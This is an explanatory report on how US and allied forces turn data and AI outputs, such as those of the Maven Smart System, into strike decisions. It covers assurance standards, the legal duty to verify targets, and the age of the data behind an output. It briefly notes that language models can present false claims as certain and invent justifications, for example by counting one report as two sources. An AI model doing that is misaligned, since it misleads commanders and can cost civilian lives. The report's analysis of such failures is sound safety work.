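# Assurance of Analytic and AI Outputs in Life-Critical Military Decisions

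## How data becomes a decision to strike

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against and match each choice with a suitable response, which may be a bomb, a jamming signal or a talk with a local leader. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's US targeting doctrine, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander may decide to engage. Few of the people involved ever see the target. They work from outputs, which are anything an analyst or system gives a decision-maker, such as a database record, an estimate, a label, a score, a ranking or a text. Many outputs now come through decision-support systems, software that gathers and processes data and offers assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person.

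The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staffs may run several phases at once and go back to earlier ones. Many allied forces use a similar cycle.

### One building, from first report to assessment

This fictional example follows the steps in US doctrine. A US joint force faces an enemy with mobile ballistic missiles. A drone crew films trucks unloading at night behind a two-story warehouse on the edge of a town, across the road from a clinic. The commander has already issued guidance on which targets take priority, what identification they require and who may validate them. Officers in the joint staff's intelligence directorate (J-2) set collection priorities. They can request more drone flights, imagery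 analysis from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and intercepted communications from the National Security Agency.

An analyst then opens an entry for the warehouse, which gets an identification code in a national database and an electronic target folder. The folder is a set of linked pages with intelligence, operational, planning and legal information. From this point on, most people who deal with the warehouse work from this folder.

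Analysts fill the folder during target development. They study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores and control links, and assess how much the warehouse contributes to that system and how quickly the enemy could replace the warehouse. They add detail in basic, intermediate and advanced stages. If the folder meets the command's quality standards after the intermediate stage, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. Advanced development comes later, and only for targets with some priority, because it includes matching weapons to the target in detail, which is slow.

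The next step may be target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional. The commander requests it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterized or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, and agencies outside the command, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the CIA, respond. Vetting is not required for every target because that would draw analysts away from the risky cases. The commander can still order a strike whatever the agencies answer. Yet the same Joint Chiefs publication describes planned targeting as yielding "properly vetted and validated" targets. A reader who finds the warehouse on a list of validated targets therefore cannot infer that any outside agency checked the facts. If the commander skipped vetting, the claim that the warehouse holds missile parts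 rests on the people who built the folder. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) does not cover vetting, which it treats as a matter for each nation.

Target validation determines whether striking a vetted target is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. A target validation board or similar body makes this decision based on the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when and how a force may fight). The commander's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, reviews the selection of targets and later the choice of forces. In a reservation to the NATO text, the United States says its own doctrine requires review by intelligence, operations and legal staff.

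When it is unclear whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes contributes to military action, NATO doctrine presumes that it does not. The United States rejects that presumption, arguing that it may demand more certainty than combat allows. Under either rule, the lawyer applies the law to the facts in the target folder, so a sound legal review can still rest on wrong facts. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, made this danger pressing.

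Once validated, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if some actions against it need further permission. The operations directorate, J-3, manages both lists. The clinic across the road belongs on the no-strike list, which J-2 maintains. It lists protected places that forces must not attack as long as those places remain protected. The strike plan depends on the entries for both buildings being correct.

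Planners next choose weapons suited to the warehouse. Trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision based on numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theater, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

For most targets, the air, land, sea and special operations components submit nominations, the air component normally drafts a single prioritized list, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes it. By then staff have condensed each target's folder into a short brief and the whole plan into a summary, so the commander may have read less about the warehouse than anyone else involved.

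Orders then go to a unit, whose planners work out the details. During execution, the staff should still check whether the warehouse matters to the objectives and whether its location is accurate. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the warehouse, the weapon's performance and the harm to the surroundings, and recommend whether to attack again.

### Planned targeting and targeting under time pressure

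The process described above is deliberate targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a 72-hour cycle for air strikes. Planners develop targets from 60 to 36 hours before the day of execution, choose weapons and aircraft from 48 to 18 hours before, and write orders from 18 to 12 hours before. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between guidance from higher headquarters and the strike.

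Planned targeting is too slow for a launcher that drives out of the warehouse one afternoon. Dynamic targeting handles such cases, usually within the current 24-hour period, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect the launcher, identify and locate it, and follow it. The fourth step includes validating the target, checking it against the no-strike list, estimating collateral damage and approving the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigor as in planned targeting but accept less detail before the strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps itself, with much less coordination. For a few time-sensitive targets, such as an approaching ship carrying weapons of mass destruction, the joint force commander may accept a higher risk in advance.

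The two modes overlap. Staff can plan an attack on the launcher in advance and leave the timing open until someone finds it. Commanders hold back only a small number of aircraft for dynamic targeting, which limits its capacity. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge it unsuited to absorbing dozens of reshuffled targets at a day or two's notice. Outsiders know the steps better than the detailed practice because the current manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

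### Four kinds of output

By the time the commander sees the warehouse on a list, the file may contain four kinds of output, each of which fails differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should name the military system they mean, because a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Decision-support software of the 1970s used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while much of today's software learns from data and some of it generates prose.

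Someone looked at the evidence about the warehouse, chose a category and typed it into the database. That person may have misread the images or copied a coordinate wrongly, or the tenant may have moved out without anyone revising the entry. Copies also become inconsistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that draw up the prioritized target list in Excel and PowerPoint, in versions that different commands struggle to keep consistent, and they name civilian harm and friendly fire as possible results.

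A computed estimate comes from a formula or simulation that people wrote down. The models that predict weapon effects use inputs such as the size, shape and hardness of the target, the altitude of release and the angle of fall. Anyone with the same model and inputs can repeat the calculation, which makes errors easier to trace than in the other kinds. The usual faults are a wrong input, such as a target folder that lists brick walls when the building has concrete ones, and use outside the conditions that the model assumes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in circumstances can shift an estimate. In its advice on decision-support software, CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. On that view, an estimate for the warehouse deserves more trust on how far the blast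 will reach than on how many patients will be in the clinic at ten in the evening.

A learned classification or ranking comes from a model that developers fit to many labeled examples, not from a rule that someone wrote. The model then marks a shape in the drone video as a launcher, or sorts forty warehouses by how much they resemble known missile stores. Such models tend to fail when the setting differs from the training data, as when a model trained on desert images is used in snow or on a new type of truck. CSET also notes that sensor coverage or enemy deception can skew the data, and that data about war itself is scarce. A model still labels an unfamiliar scene, and if the label is wrong, it looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

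Generated text comes from large language models, which compose sentences from patterns in their training material and from documents the user supplies. Vendors advertise these models for briefings and draft reports. CSET warns that they can present false information as if it were certain, produce false justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. For example, a summary of the warehouse folder might include the phrase "two sources confirm" when the folder holds one report filed twice.

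Products often combine different kinds of output. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that, according to the company, detects objects in imagery, reads text automatically, sends alerts based on rules the user sets, and answers questions in plain English. A fluent answer about the warehouse could draw on both a label assigned by a trained model and a ten-year-old record. An analyst has to trace each part of the answer to its source to judge it.

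### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, systems of this type do six things: take in many kinds of data, from sensor reports and imagery to logistics files and social media; generate information for particular users; let users build their own displays; automate steps that follow a decision; share one body of knowledge among units; and exchange data directly with other military systems. By 2025 the Maven Smart System also included large language models.

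Maven is used in several phases of the targeting cycle. It holds targets that staff have developed or are still developing, and shows them in real time to every unit with access. It also tracks the state of artillery units. After a person approves, it passes the target data and the order to fire to the artillery's existing control system, so soldiers don't have to retype coordinates. It also supports assessment afterwards.

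The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the results as not especially good, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licenses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their account of the system's role in the 2026 campaign against Iran on press reports and public statements by US Central Command.

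According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The comparison comes from an earlier analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so repeating it in a second CSET publication does not independently confirm it. It covers an Army corps and its artillery and missiles. Planning air strikes is considerably more complex, and the comparable system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose for it does not yet exist. Sensors, networks and weapons also changed in the 19 years between the two dates, so it is hard to credit the software with the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy. Even if the 20 people process as many targets as the 2,000 did, they may misidentify more or fewer of them.

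Faster target nomination can also reduce the share of targets that receive optional checks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn work of hours or days into seconds. Suppose outside agencies can vet 20 targets a day. They can check half the targets if a staff nominates 40, but only one in twenty if better software lets the same staff nominate 400. Unless vetting speeds up too, a growing share of targets will reach the commander supported only by the folder.

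### Verification, validation and assurance

People who test software and people who select targets use many of the same words to mean different things. "Verification" means checking that something is correct, so it is clear only when the thing being checked is named. Software testers verify that a system meets its specification, for instance that it displays coordinates to the required precision. People who select targets verify that a claim about a target is true, for instance that a warehouse holds missile parts today.

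System validation means checking that a system is fit for its intended use. A launcher detector can pass verification because it meets a specification for good results in clear daylight, yet fail system validation because the crews fly at night. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on an output or a system for a stated use. It includes test results, records of where the data came from, and reasons for thinking that the tests resemble the operation.

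Targeteers, the specialists who develop and nominate targets, mostly use "validation" for the board's decision that a strike would be lawful and useful. But under US doctrine, staffs also validate requests for intelligence collection and, during execution, "confirm, verify, and validate" earlier decisions. A tester who hears that a warehouse is validated may therefore assume that its contents have been checked, while a targeteer who hears that a detector is validated may trust its label for that particular building. Both the warehouse and the detector can be validated even if the building has been used to sell furniture since the spring.

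## When an output counts as life-critical

Military staffs produce far more outputs than they can check closely, and most errors hurt nobody, so staffs have to decide which outputs need the most scrutiny. An output is life-critical if it strongly influences a decision, an error in it could lead to deaths, and no later step is likely to catch the error in time.

Severity includes deaths from inaction. A launcher that analysts overlook can kill as many people as a strike on a misidentified clinic. To judge influence, staff can ask whether the commander would have acted differently if the output had pointed the other way. If not, the output has little influence, however grave its subject. To judge the chance of correction, they have to name the step that would catch the error. That step counts only if the person doing it has information from another source, enough time, and the authority to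 stop the action. For example, a lawyer who reads the same target folder as everyone else can catch a legal mistake but will rarely catch a wrong address.

Suppose a staff nominates 400 targets and 2 percent of the identifications, or eight, are wrong. If commanders follow the identification nine times in ten, about seven of the eight errors lead to a strike order. If later checks catch half of those, between three and four strikes still hit the wrong place. If the checks catch 95 percent, about one strike hits the wrong place for every 1,100 nominations.

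The definition leaves out how often the output is wrong because staff need the grade to decide how much testing to demand, and they seldom know the error rate before testing. A very reliable output can therefore still be life-critical. The grade applies to a particular use of an output, so the same software can produce life-critical outputs in one office and harmless ones in another.

### Four outputs put to the test

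An output can be life-critical even if it has nothing to do with a strike. A fuel forecast, for example, is usually routine logistics. If a battalion's forecast for the week is too low, the depot notices by the fourth day and sends another truck. But the same forecast is life-critical when planners use it to stock a remote airstrip where medical evacuation helicopters refuel, because a crew could discover the shortage only on landing, with a patient on board and no other fuel within range.

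Errors in a target ranking are inherently severe, but analysts are more likely to catch a harmless site ranked too high than a real target ranked too low. Suppose software ranks forty warehouses as possible missile stores, and analysts have time to examine only the top ten. An analyst may spot the mistake if a furniture store ranks third, but nobody will examine the real missile store if it ranks thirty-first. If staff say that a person reviews every recommendation, that is true only of the top ten.

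An imagery change alert flags a site that looks different from an earlier picture. False alerts waste time but seldom lead to deaths, because an analyst compares the two pictures and dismisses the alert. Missed changes are harder to catch. If a clinic moves into a former barracks and no alert appears, staff may take the silence as confirmation that the old record is still correct. The absence of an alert is then a life-critical output if a strike plan depends on it. An alert that looks correct can also be life-critical when it leads a drone crew to pursue a moving truck with only minutes to check.

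Several people will discuss a background intelligence summary of a region's politics before anyone acts on it. But a commander and the officers who brief the commander may all rely on the same half-page summary of a target folder, so nobody is likely to notice if it counts one report as two sources. This is true whether a language model or an officer wrote the summary.

### How existing standards grade scrutiny

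Engineers and government analysts had ways to match scrutiny to risk long before language models. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades software by the severity of a possible accident and by how much control the software has, rather than starting from a failure rate. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that software is generally specific to its application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, reproduces the resulting matrix, in which index 1 calls for the most rigorous work.

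| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single death makes an accident catastrophic. At index 1, engineers analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 3, they may skip analyzing the design and code.

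The target ranking fits this scheme badly. "Influential" software generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid an accident. An assessor who puts the ranking in this category can give it no grade stricter than 3, even though people may die. The category above it includes software whose information feeds critical decisions, provided that the system has several independent safeguards against each hazard. A ranking that feeds critical decisions without such safeguards matches neither description well, and if an assessor puts it in the lower category, it gets less scrutiny because it lacks safeguards. The standard also concerns accidents, which it defines by unintentional harm, whereas a strike on a misidentified building is a deliberate act based on a mistake.

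The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out a broader scheme for anyone who produces or commissions analysis for the UK government. It requires some assurance of all analysis, with an assurer who is independent of the analyst. The amount of assurance needed depends on the possible effects of an error, the complexity and novelty of the method, and how heavily the decision relies on the analysis. Analysis that is one part of a broad evidence base needs less assurance than analysis that is the sole basis for a decision, but the evidence base as a whole still needs extensive assurance.

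The guidance combines the effect of an error with its likelihood in a risk matrix. The example matrix in the Government Analysis Function's *Proportionality*, a draft chapter without official status, rates an error with critical effects as a medium risk when it is unlikely and a high risk once it is a "realistic possibility". It never rates such an error as a low risk, however good the evidence. The published guidance says that staff should not tolerate a high risk but should reduce it, transfer it or stop. If they have to accept it, the person who commissioned the analysis should fully understand it. Analysts can rarely change the effects of an error, so they mostly work to make errors less likely.

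The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, comes closest to the definition of life-critical given above. It applies to decision-support tools, object detection in surveillance imagery and software that proposes courses of action. Confidence in a system must match people's reliance on it. When AI advises an operator, project teams should identify the operator's other sources and where those come from, to learn how much influence the AI may have. For important or risky decisions, a subject matter expert should also check the output.

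Each use also gets a risk rating that determines who must approve it. Critical and severe ratings go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant in the Ministry of Defence, or in exceptional cases to ministers. But the ministry bases approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if all controls work as intended. A project team can therefore lower the rating of a target ranking by listing "human review" as a control, without showing that reviewers catch wrong rankings. The rating is compulsory, but the directive only recommends the analysis of influence and the expert check, using "should" instead of "must".

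The ministry describes much of the directive as something to aim for, because many supporting tools were still in development. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the requirement to monitor performance in use has not yet led to concrete contract terms. Even so, a British team that builds a target-ranking tool has to rate it and find someone to approve it, whereas an American team that follows only the safety standard could finish with a middling software grade.

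### Rules for weapons and the gap around decision support

The best-known American rules on military autonomy apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Most autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are certain defensive systems that a human operator supervises.

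The directive applies only to weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, shows them to an operator and prioritizes them. If a contractor builds a ranking algorithm into a missile battery, the testing requirements apply, although the senior review does not. The directive may not apply to the same algorithm if a staff runs it in a browser and sends the result to the battery by message, even though the wrong building can end up as the target in both cases.

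American decision support is still covered by the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for testing and assurance across a system's whole life and are not limited to weapons. But the principles are broad and do not designate an official to approve a target-ranking tool. Human Rights Watch (2023) also points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

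International law has a similar boundary. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. A ranking tool is arguably part of a method of warfare because it shapes whom a force attacks, even though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. One objection is that this reading would also cover maps, radios and spreadsheets. The three properties of a life-critical output could be used to draw the line, since a radio does not choose among warehouses, but the treaty contains no such test.

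The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, though Department policy still requires legal reviews of weapons. The UK is a party, and its Ministry of Defence requires project teams to seek legal advice at the start of every AI project, whether or not the product is a weapon. Even a legal review that covers decision support can assess only whether a system can be used lawfully, and cannot establish that a later output about a particular warehouse is true.

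### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on a particular attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. These duties are the same whether the information came from a scout, a database or a language model, so they close part of the gap that the weapons rules leave. Planners and decision-makers cannot meet them by showing that the software passed its tests.

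When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It also stated that commanders have to decide on the basis of the information reasonably available to them at the time. A second drone flight may be feasible before a strike on a warehouse that has been on the target list for a month, but not before a strike on a launcher that will fire in four minutes.

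A commander's preparations affect what is feasible later. In 2000, a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations. The committee's report is not a judgment and binds no court, but its reasoning is relevant to a staff that buys software to nominate ten times as many targets and adds no one to check them. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for failing to verify a target if the staff caused the shortage itself.

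Article 57 does not bind the United States as a treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. The United States has criticized the method of the Red Cross study that set out such rules. In 1987, however, Michael Matheson, a State Department legal adviser, said that the United States supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions to minimize harm to civilians. The United States has also accepted nearly the same definition of "feasible" in a treaty on mines that it ratified.

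The United States has also moved away from its rejection of NATO's presumption about doubtful objects. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised rule does not specify how strong that information must be, and both an unchecked classifier label and a report that three analysts have confirmed count as information.

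### Why graver consequences call for stronger evidence

The argument for demanding more evidence when lives are at stake has four premises:

1. Any output may be wrong, so anyone who acts on it accepts some chance of acting on a falsehood.
2. The harm from acting on a false output can differ greatly from the benefit of acting on a true one.
3. Acting is justified only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.
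4. A decision-maker needs good reason to believe that this condition holds, and cannot simply assume it.

Let p be the probability that the output is true, B the benefit of acting if it is true, and H the harm of acting if it is false. The third premise then requires p × B to exceed (1 − p) × H, which means p must exceed H / (H + B). If harm and benefit are equal, p must exceed 50 percent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and if it is 99 times the benefit, to 99 percent. Claiming a probability that high requires strong evidence. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, similarly argues that national security systems must meet a higher threshold because tolerance for error is low.

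The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, not on the stakes alone, so it falls when inaction would also be deadly. Critics can also dispute the third premise, because H and B put deaths and military gains on one scale, and people disagree about how to do that. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the benefit, and it requires feasible verification even when a rough calculation already favors the strike. The calculation helps a staff decide where to focus its checks, but it cannot make a strike lawful.

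### The argument from speed

Delay also causes deaths. Suppose a 20-minute check would cut the chance of a wrong identification from 10 to 2 percent, and a strike on the wrong building would kill 30 people. The check saves 2.4 lives on average. Suppose also that waiting creates a 10 percent chance that a launcher escapes and kills 15 people. Waiting then causes 1.5 deaths on average, so the check is worthwhile. If the chance of escape is 40 percent, waiting causes six deaths on average and the check does more harm than good, so requiring the same evidence in both cases would lead to avoidable deaths.

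This argument works well for launchers but poorly for warehouses, because the planned air-strike cycle takes days and many records sit in databases for years before anyone uses them. Staff can check the no-strike list, old coordinates and the limits of a classifier in advance. When time does run out, the AQuA Book advises dealing with the greatest risks first and telling the person who commissioned the work which risks remain. A commander who knows that nobody has confirmed a building's use since last year can still order the strike or send a drone to check the building first.

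The official American case for speed concerns a different delay, the time it takes to get AI to soldiers. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made this case in a strategy memorandum of January 9. The Secretary of War describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not say whether "alignment" means the behavior of AI models or agreement among offices. In one project, the department will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department also wants to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

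The memorandum's passage on testing is ambiguous. It orders the elimination of "blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and several other activities, which could mean faster testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Read literally, this power could extend to Directive 3000.09 and the system safety standard, which are both department policy. The board could not waive the law of war.

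The memorandum has a serious argument behind it. If a new system identifies targets better than the current method, each month of delay exposes soldiers and civilians to errors the new system would have prevented. An adversary may also adapt faster than a slow test program can respond. The department expects field experiments to produce feedback within days, which could reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss. Not all delay comes from rigorous testing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes an assurance process for the US military, attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about how to develop, test, assure and buy AI. Clearer requirements could save time without weakening any check.

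The argument assumes that the new system is better, which is what testing is meant to find out. Field use can show this only if users learn when an output was wrong. A soldier notices when an artillery message fails to arrive, but a strike may bury the evidence that a building was misidentified, and an assessment that records the building as destroyed will look like a success. The memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, along with benchmarks for the objectivity of models, but its public text contains no measure of wrong identifications or civilian harm. Frequent model updates make this worse, because a test result applies only to the version tested. JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behavior after an update, and a 30-day schedule leaves little time for that.

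There is a strong case for fielding a tool first and fixing it later if it only sorts maintenance requests, because users see the errors and can reverse them. That case is weak for life-critical outputs, because people may not notice an error and cannot undo it.

### Human error as the comparison

People also get targets wrong, so making some errors is not a good reason to reject a system if the staff it assists makes more. JSP 936 likewise allows developers to argue, where AI replaces human decision-making, that the risk is no greater than before. It also requires existing performance targets to be reconsidered, so an old error rate is not acceptable merely because people have tolerated it.

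A fair comparison requires measuring how often the staff was wrong on cases of similar difficulty before the software arrived, and few armed forces publish such figures. It should also compare the staff's performance with and without the software, because even a good classifier can make a team worse if people use it badly.

The number of errors also depends on how many targets the staff nominates. If analysts misidentify 10 percent of 40 targets, they make four errors. Software that cuts the error rate to 5 percent but helps the staff nominate 400 targets results in 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the additional targets the force needed to strike.

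If ten units use the same model, a single fault can also put the same kind of building on all ten lists, and their agreement is then no evidence that the lists are correct. Ten analysts working separately tend to make different mistakes, and one may notice another's.

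## Where the data behind an output comes from and how old it is

When a commander reads that a building is a warehouse, the claim depends on someone who looked at the building, perhaps years ago, and on every person and program that has handled the record since. Four concepts help to judge such a claim. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. Currency is how recently someone checked the data against the world, which may have been long before the file was last edited. Coverage is the share of the relevant places, people or events that the data includes. Ground truth is the set of facts against which staff score an output, such as what the building actually contained on a given night.

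### How each can fail on its own

A record can be accurate, current and part of a complete list but still lack provenance. For example, the no-strike list has an entry for the clinic across the road from the fictional warehouse. The address is right, a health official confirmed it last week, and the list includes every other clinic in town, but whoever typed the entry did not record the source. A reviewer therefore cannot tell the entry from a guess and has to check it from scratch or take it on trust.

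Suppose an embassy attaché visited the clinic in 2016 and the entry includes the attaché's name, the date and a photograph. If the clinic moved in 2021, the entry protects an empty building but not the patients at the new address. Good provenance can make an outdated entry look more trustworthy than it is.

The no-strike list has a coverage gap if staff compiled it from the health ministry's register, which omits private clinics, even if every entry is accurate, recent and well sourced. An analyst who checks the list for the area around the warehouse finds nothing and may conclude that the area is clear, although nobody looked for private clinics there. Staff can estimate such gaps by comparing the list with one that someone else compiled. If a phone book shows 50 clinics and the no-strike list includes 41 of them, the list covers about 82 percent of the clinics that advertise a phone number.

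Ground truth is hardest to get when nobody can inspect the site in person. Analysts may have yesterday's images of the whole town, with a full record of which sensor took them, and still have to score a launcher detector against their own interpretation of the rooftops. A score of 95 percent then means that the detector's output matches the analysts' judgment 95 percent of the time. If both mistake a bus depot for a missile store, the shared error counts as a correct detection.

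The age of data is easy to misread because software stamps a record with the date of its last edit. An analyst who corrects a spelling mistake in a building's record today gives it today's date, even if nobody has seen the building since 2016. How long such records stay reliable depends on how often buildings of that kind change use. If a fraction r of them change use each year, the share of records still correct after t years is about (1 − r)^t. With r at 3 percent, 74 percent of records are still correct after ten years and 54 percent after twenty. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a 2026 article in The Decoder that draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

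The same formula shows how long a staff can let its records age if it wants 95 percent of them to be correct. The limit is ln(0.95) / ln(1 − r) years, where r is the share of places that change each year. That is about five years if r is 1 percent, but only 12 weeks if it is 20 percent. One expiry date for a whole database would therefore be too strict for refineries, which usually stay refineries, and too lax for offices, which change tenants, and for schools in a war zone, which may become shelters within days.

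### Training data and the data a system receives in use

Developers fit a learned model to training data. Once in service, the model works on operating data, the records and sensor feeds it receives that day. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists geographic information, communications, biometric data, audio signals and satellite imagery among the inputs of military decision-support systems.

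A well-trained model can still give a misleading output if the data it is given in use is inaccurate or out of date. Suppose a model learned from thousands of accurately labeled images to tell barracks from civilian buildings. An analyst gives it a 2016 image of a site, and it labels the site a barracks. That was correct in 2016, but a clinic moved in five years later. A language model that summarizes the target folder has the same problem. It can reproduce an old entry accurately and still mislead the commander, and a newer model would repeat the error. A computed estimate needs no training data but goes wrong in the same way if an input is out of date.

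The opposite failure occurs when a model trained on other terrain is given a current image. A developer can address this by retraining the model, whereas correcting a stale record requires a new observation. A vendor can fully document the training data and still not know the age of the records that a particular headquarters will load.

Documentation of training data is uneven. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI program through the planning steps of the Defense Department's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions for governing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and managing drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. Supplemental documents fill some of the gaps, but each program office has to work out how they apply. The study examines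 policy documents, so it does not show what real offices do. Lugo and Davis also see a need for an AI bill of materials, an inventory that includes the origin of datasets and the settings used in training. Such an inventory could show a staff that its launcher detector was trained without images of snow, but not that the image on the screen is ten years old.

### Rules for describing sources

American intelligence analysts have a formal way to record where their claims come from, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive. In July 2026, an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists still listed the January 2015 version.

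The directive requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note gives the originator, the publication date, and an identifier that readers can use to retrieve the source. It should cite the most original source suitable for the analysis. An analyst who follows this rule will trace the two reports about the warehouse to the same informant and count them as one source.

A report published yesterday may describe a visit made in 2016, so analysts must add a source descriptor when the information is much older or newer than the publication. A descriptor is a short note on anything that affects the quality of a source, including possible deception, bias, and its "age and continued currency". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, though this may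 be the most useful part for a commander with only five minutes to read.

The directive's definition of an analytic product includes databases, but the sourcing rules bind only the types of product that agencies designate, so they cover a target folder only if it falls under one of those types. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, analysts may send out a product without full sourcing and have up to 30 days to reissue it with the sources included. The planned air-strike cycle takes about three days, so a strike could take place nearly four weeks before the fully sourced version is issued.

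In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that the standard also covers services that use AI. A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods.

### Rating the source and the information separately

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

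| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's earlier reporting. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) requires an F for any source without a history and warns that an F does not necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. Likewise, a 6 means the evaluator has nothing to compare the information with. The NATO text that Dragos posted requires evaluators to consider the two ratings independently, since good sources make mistakes and liars sometimes tell the truth.

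The same text defines a rating of 5 as information that positively contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from a target's usual behavior. An evaluator who follows this definition literally can therefore rate an accurate report of change as improbable. For example, if every earlier report describes a barracks, an accurate report that a clinic has moved in contradicts them all and will be rated 5.

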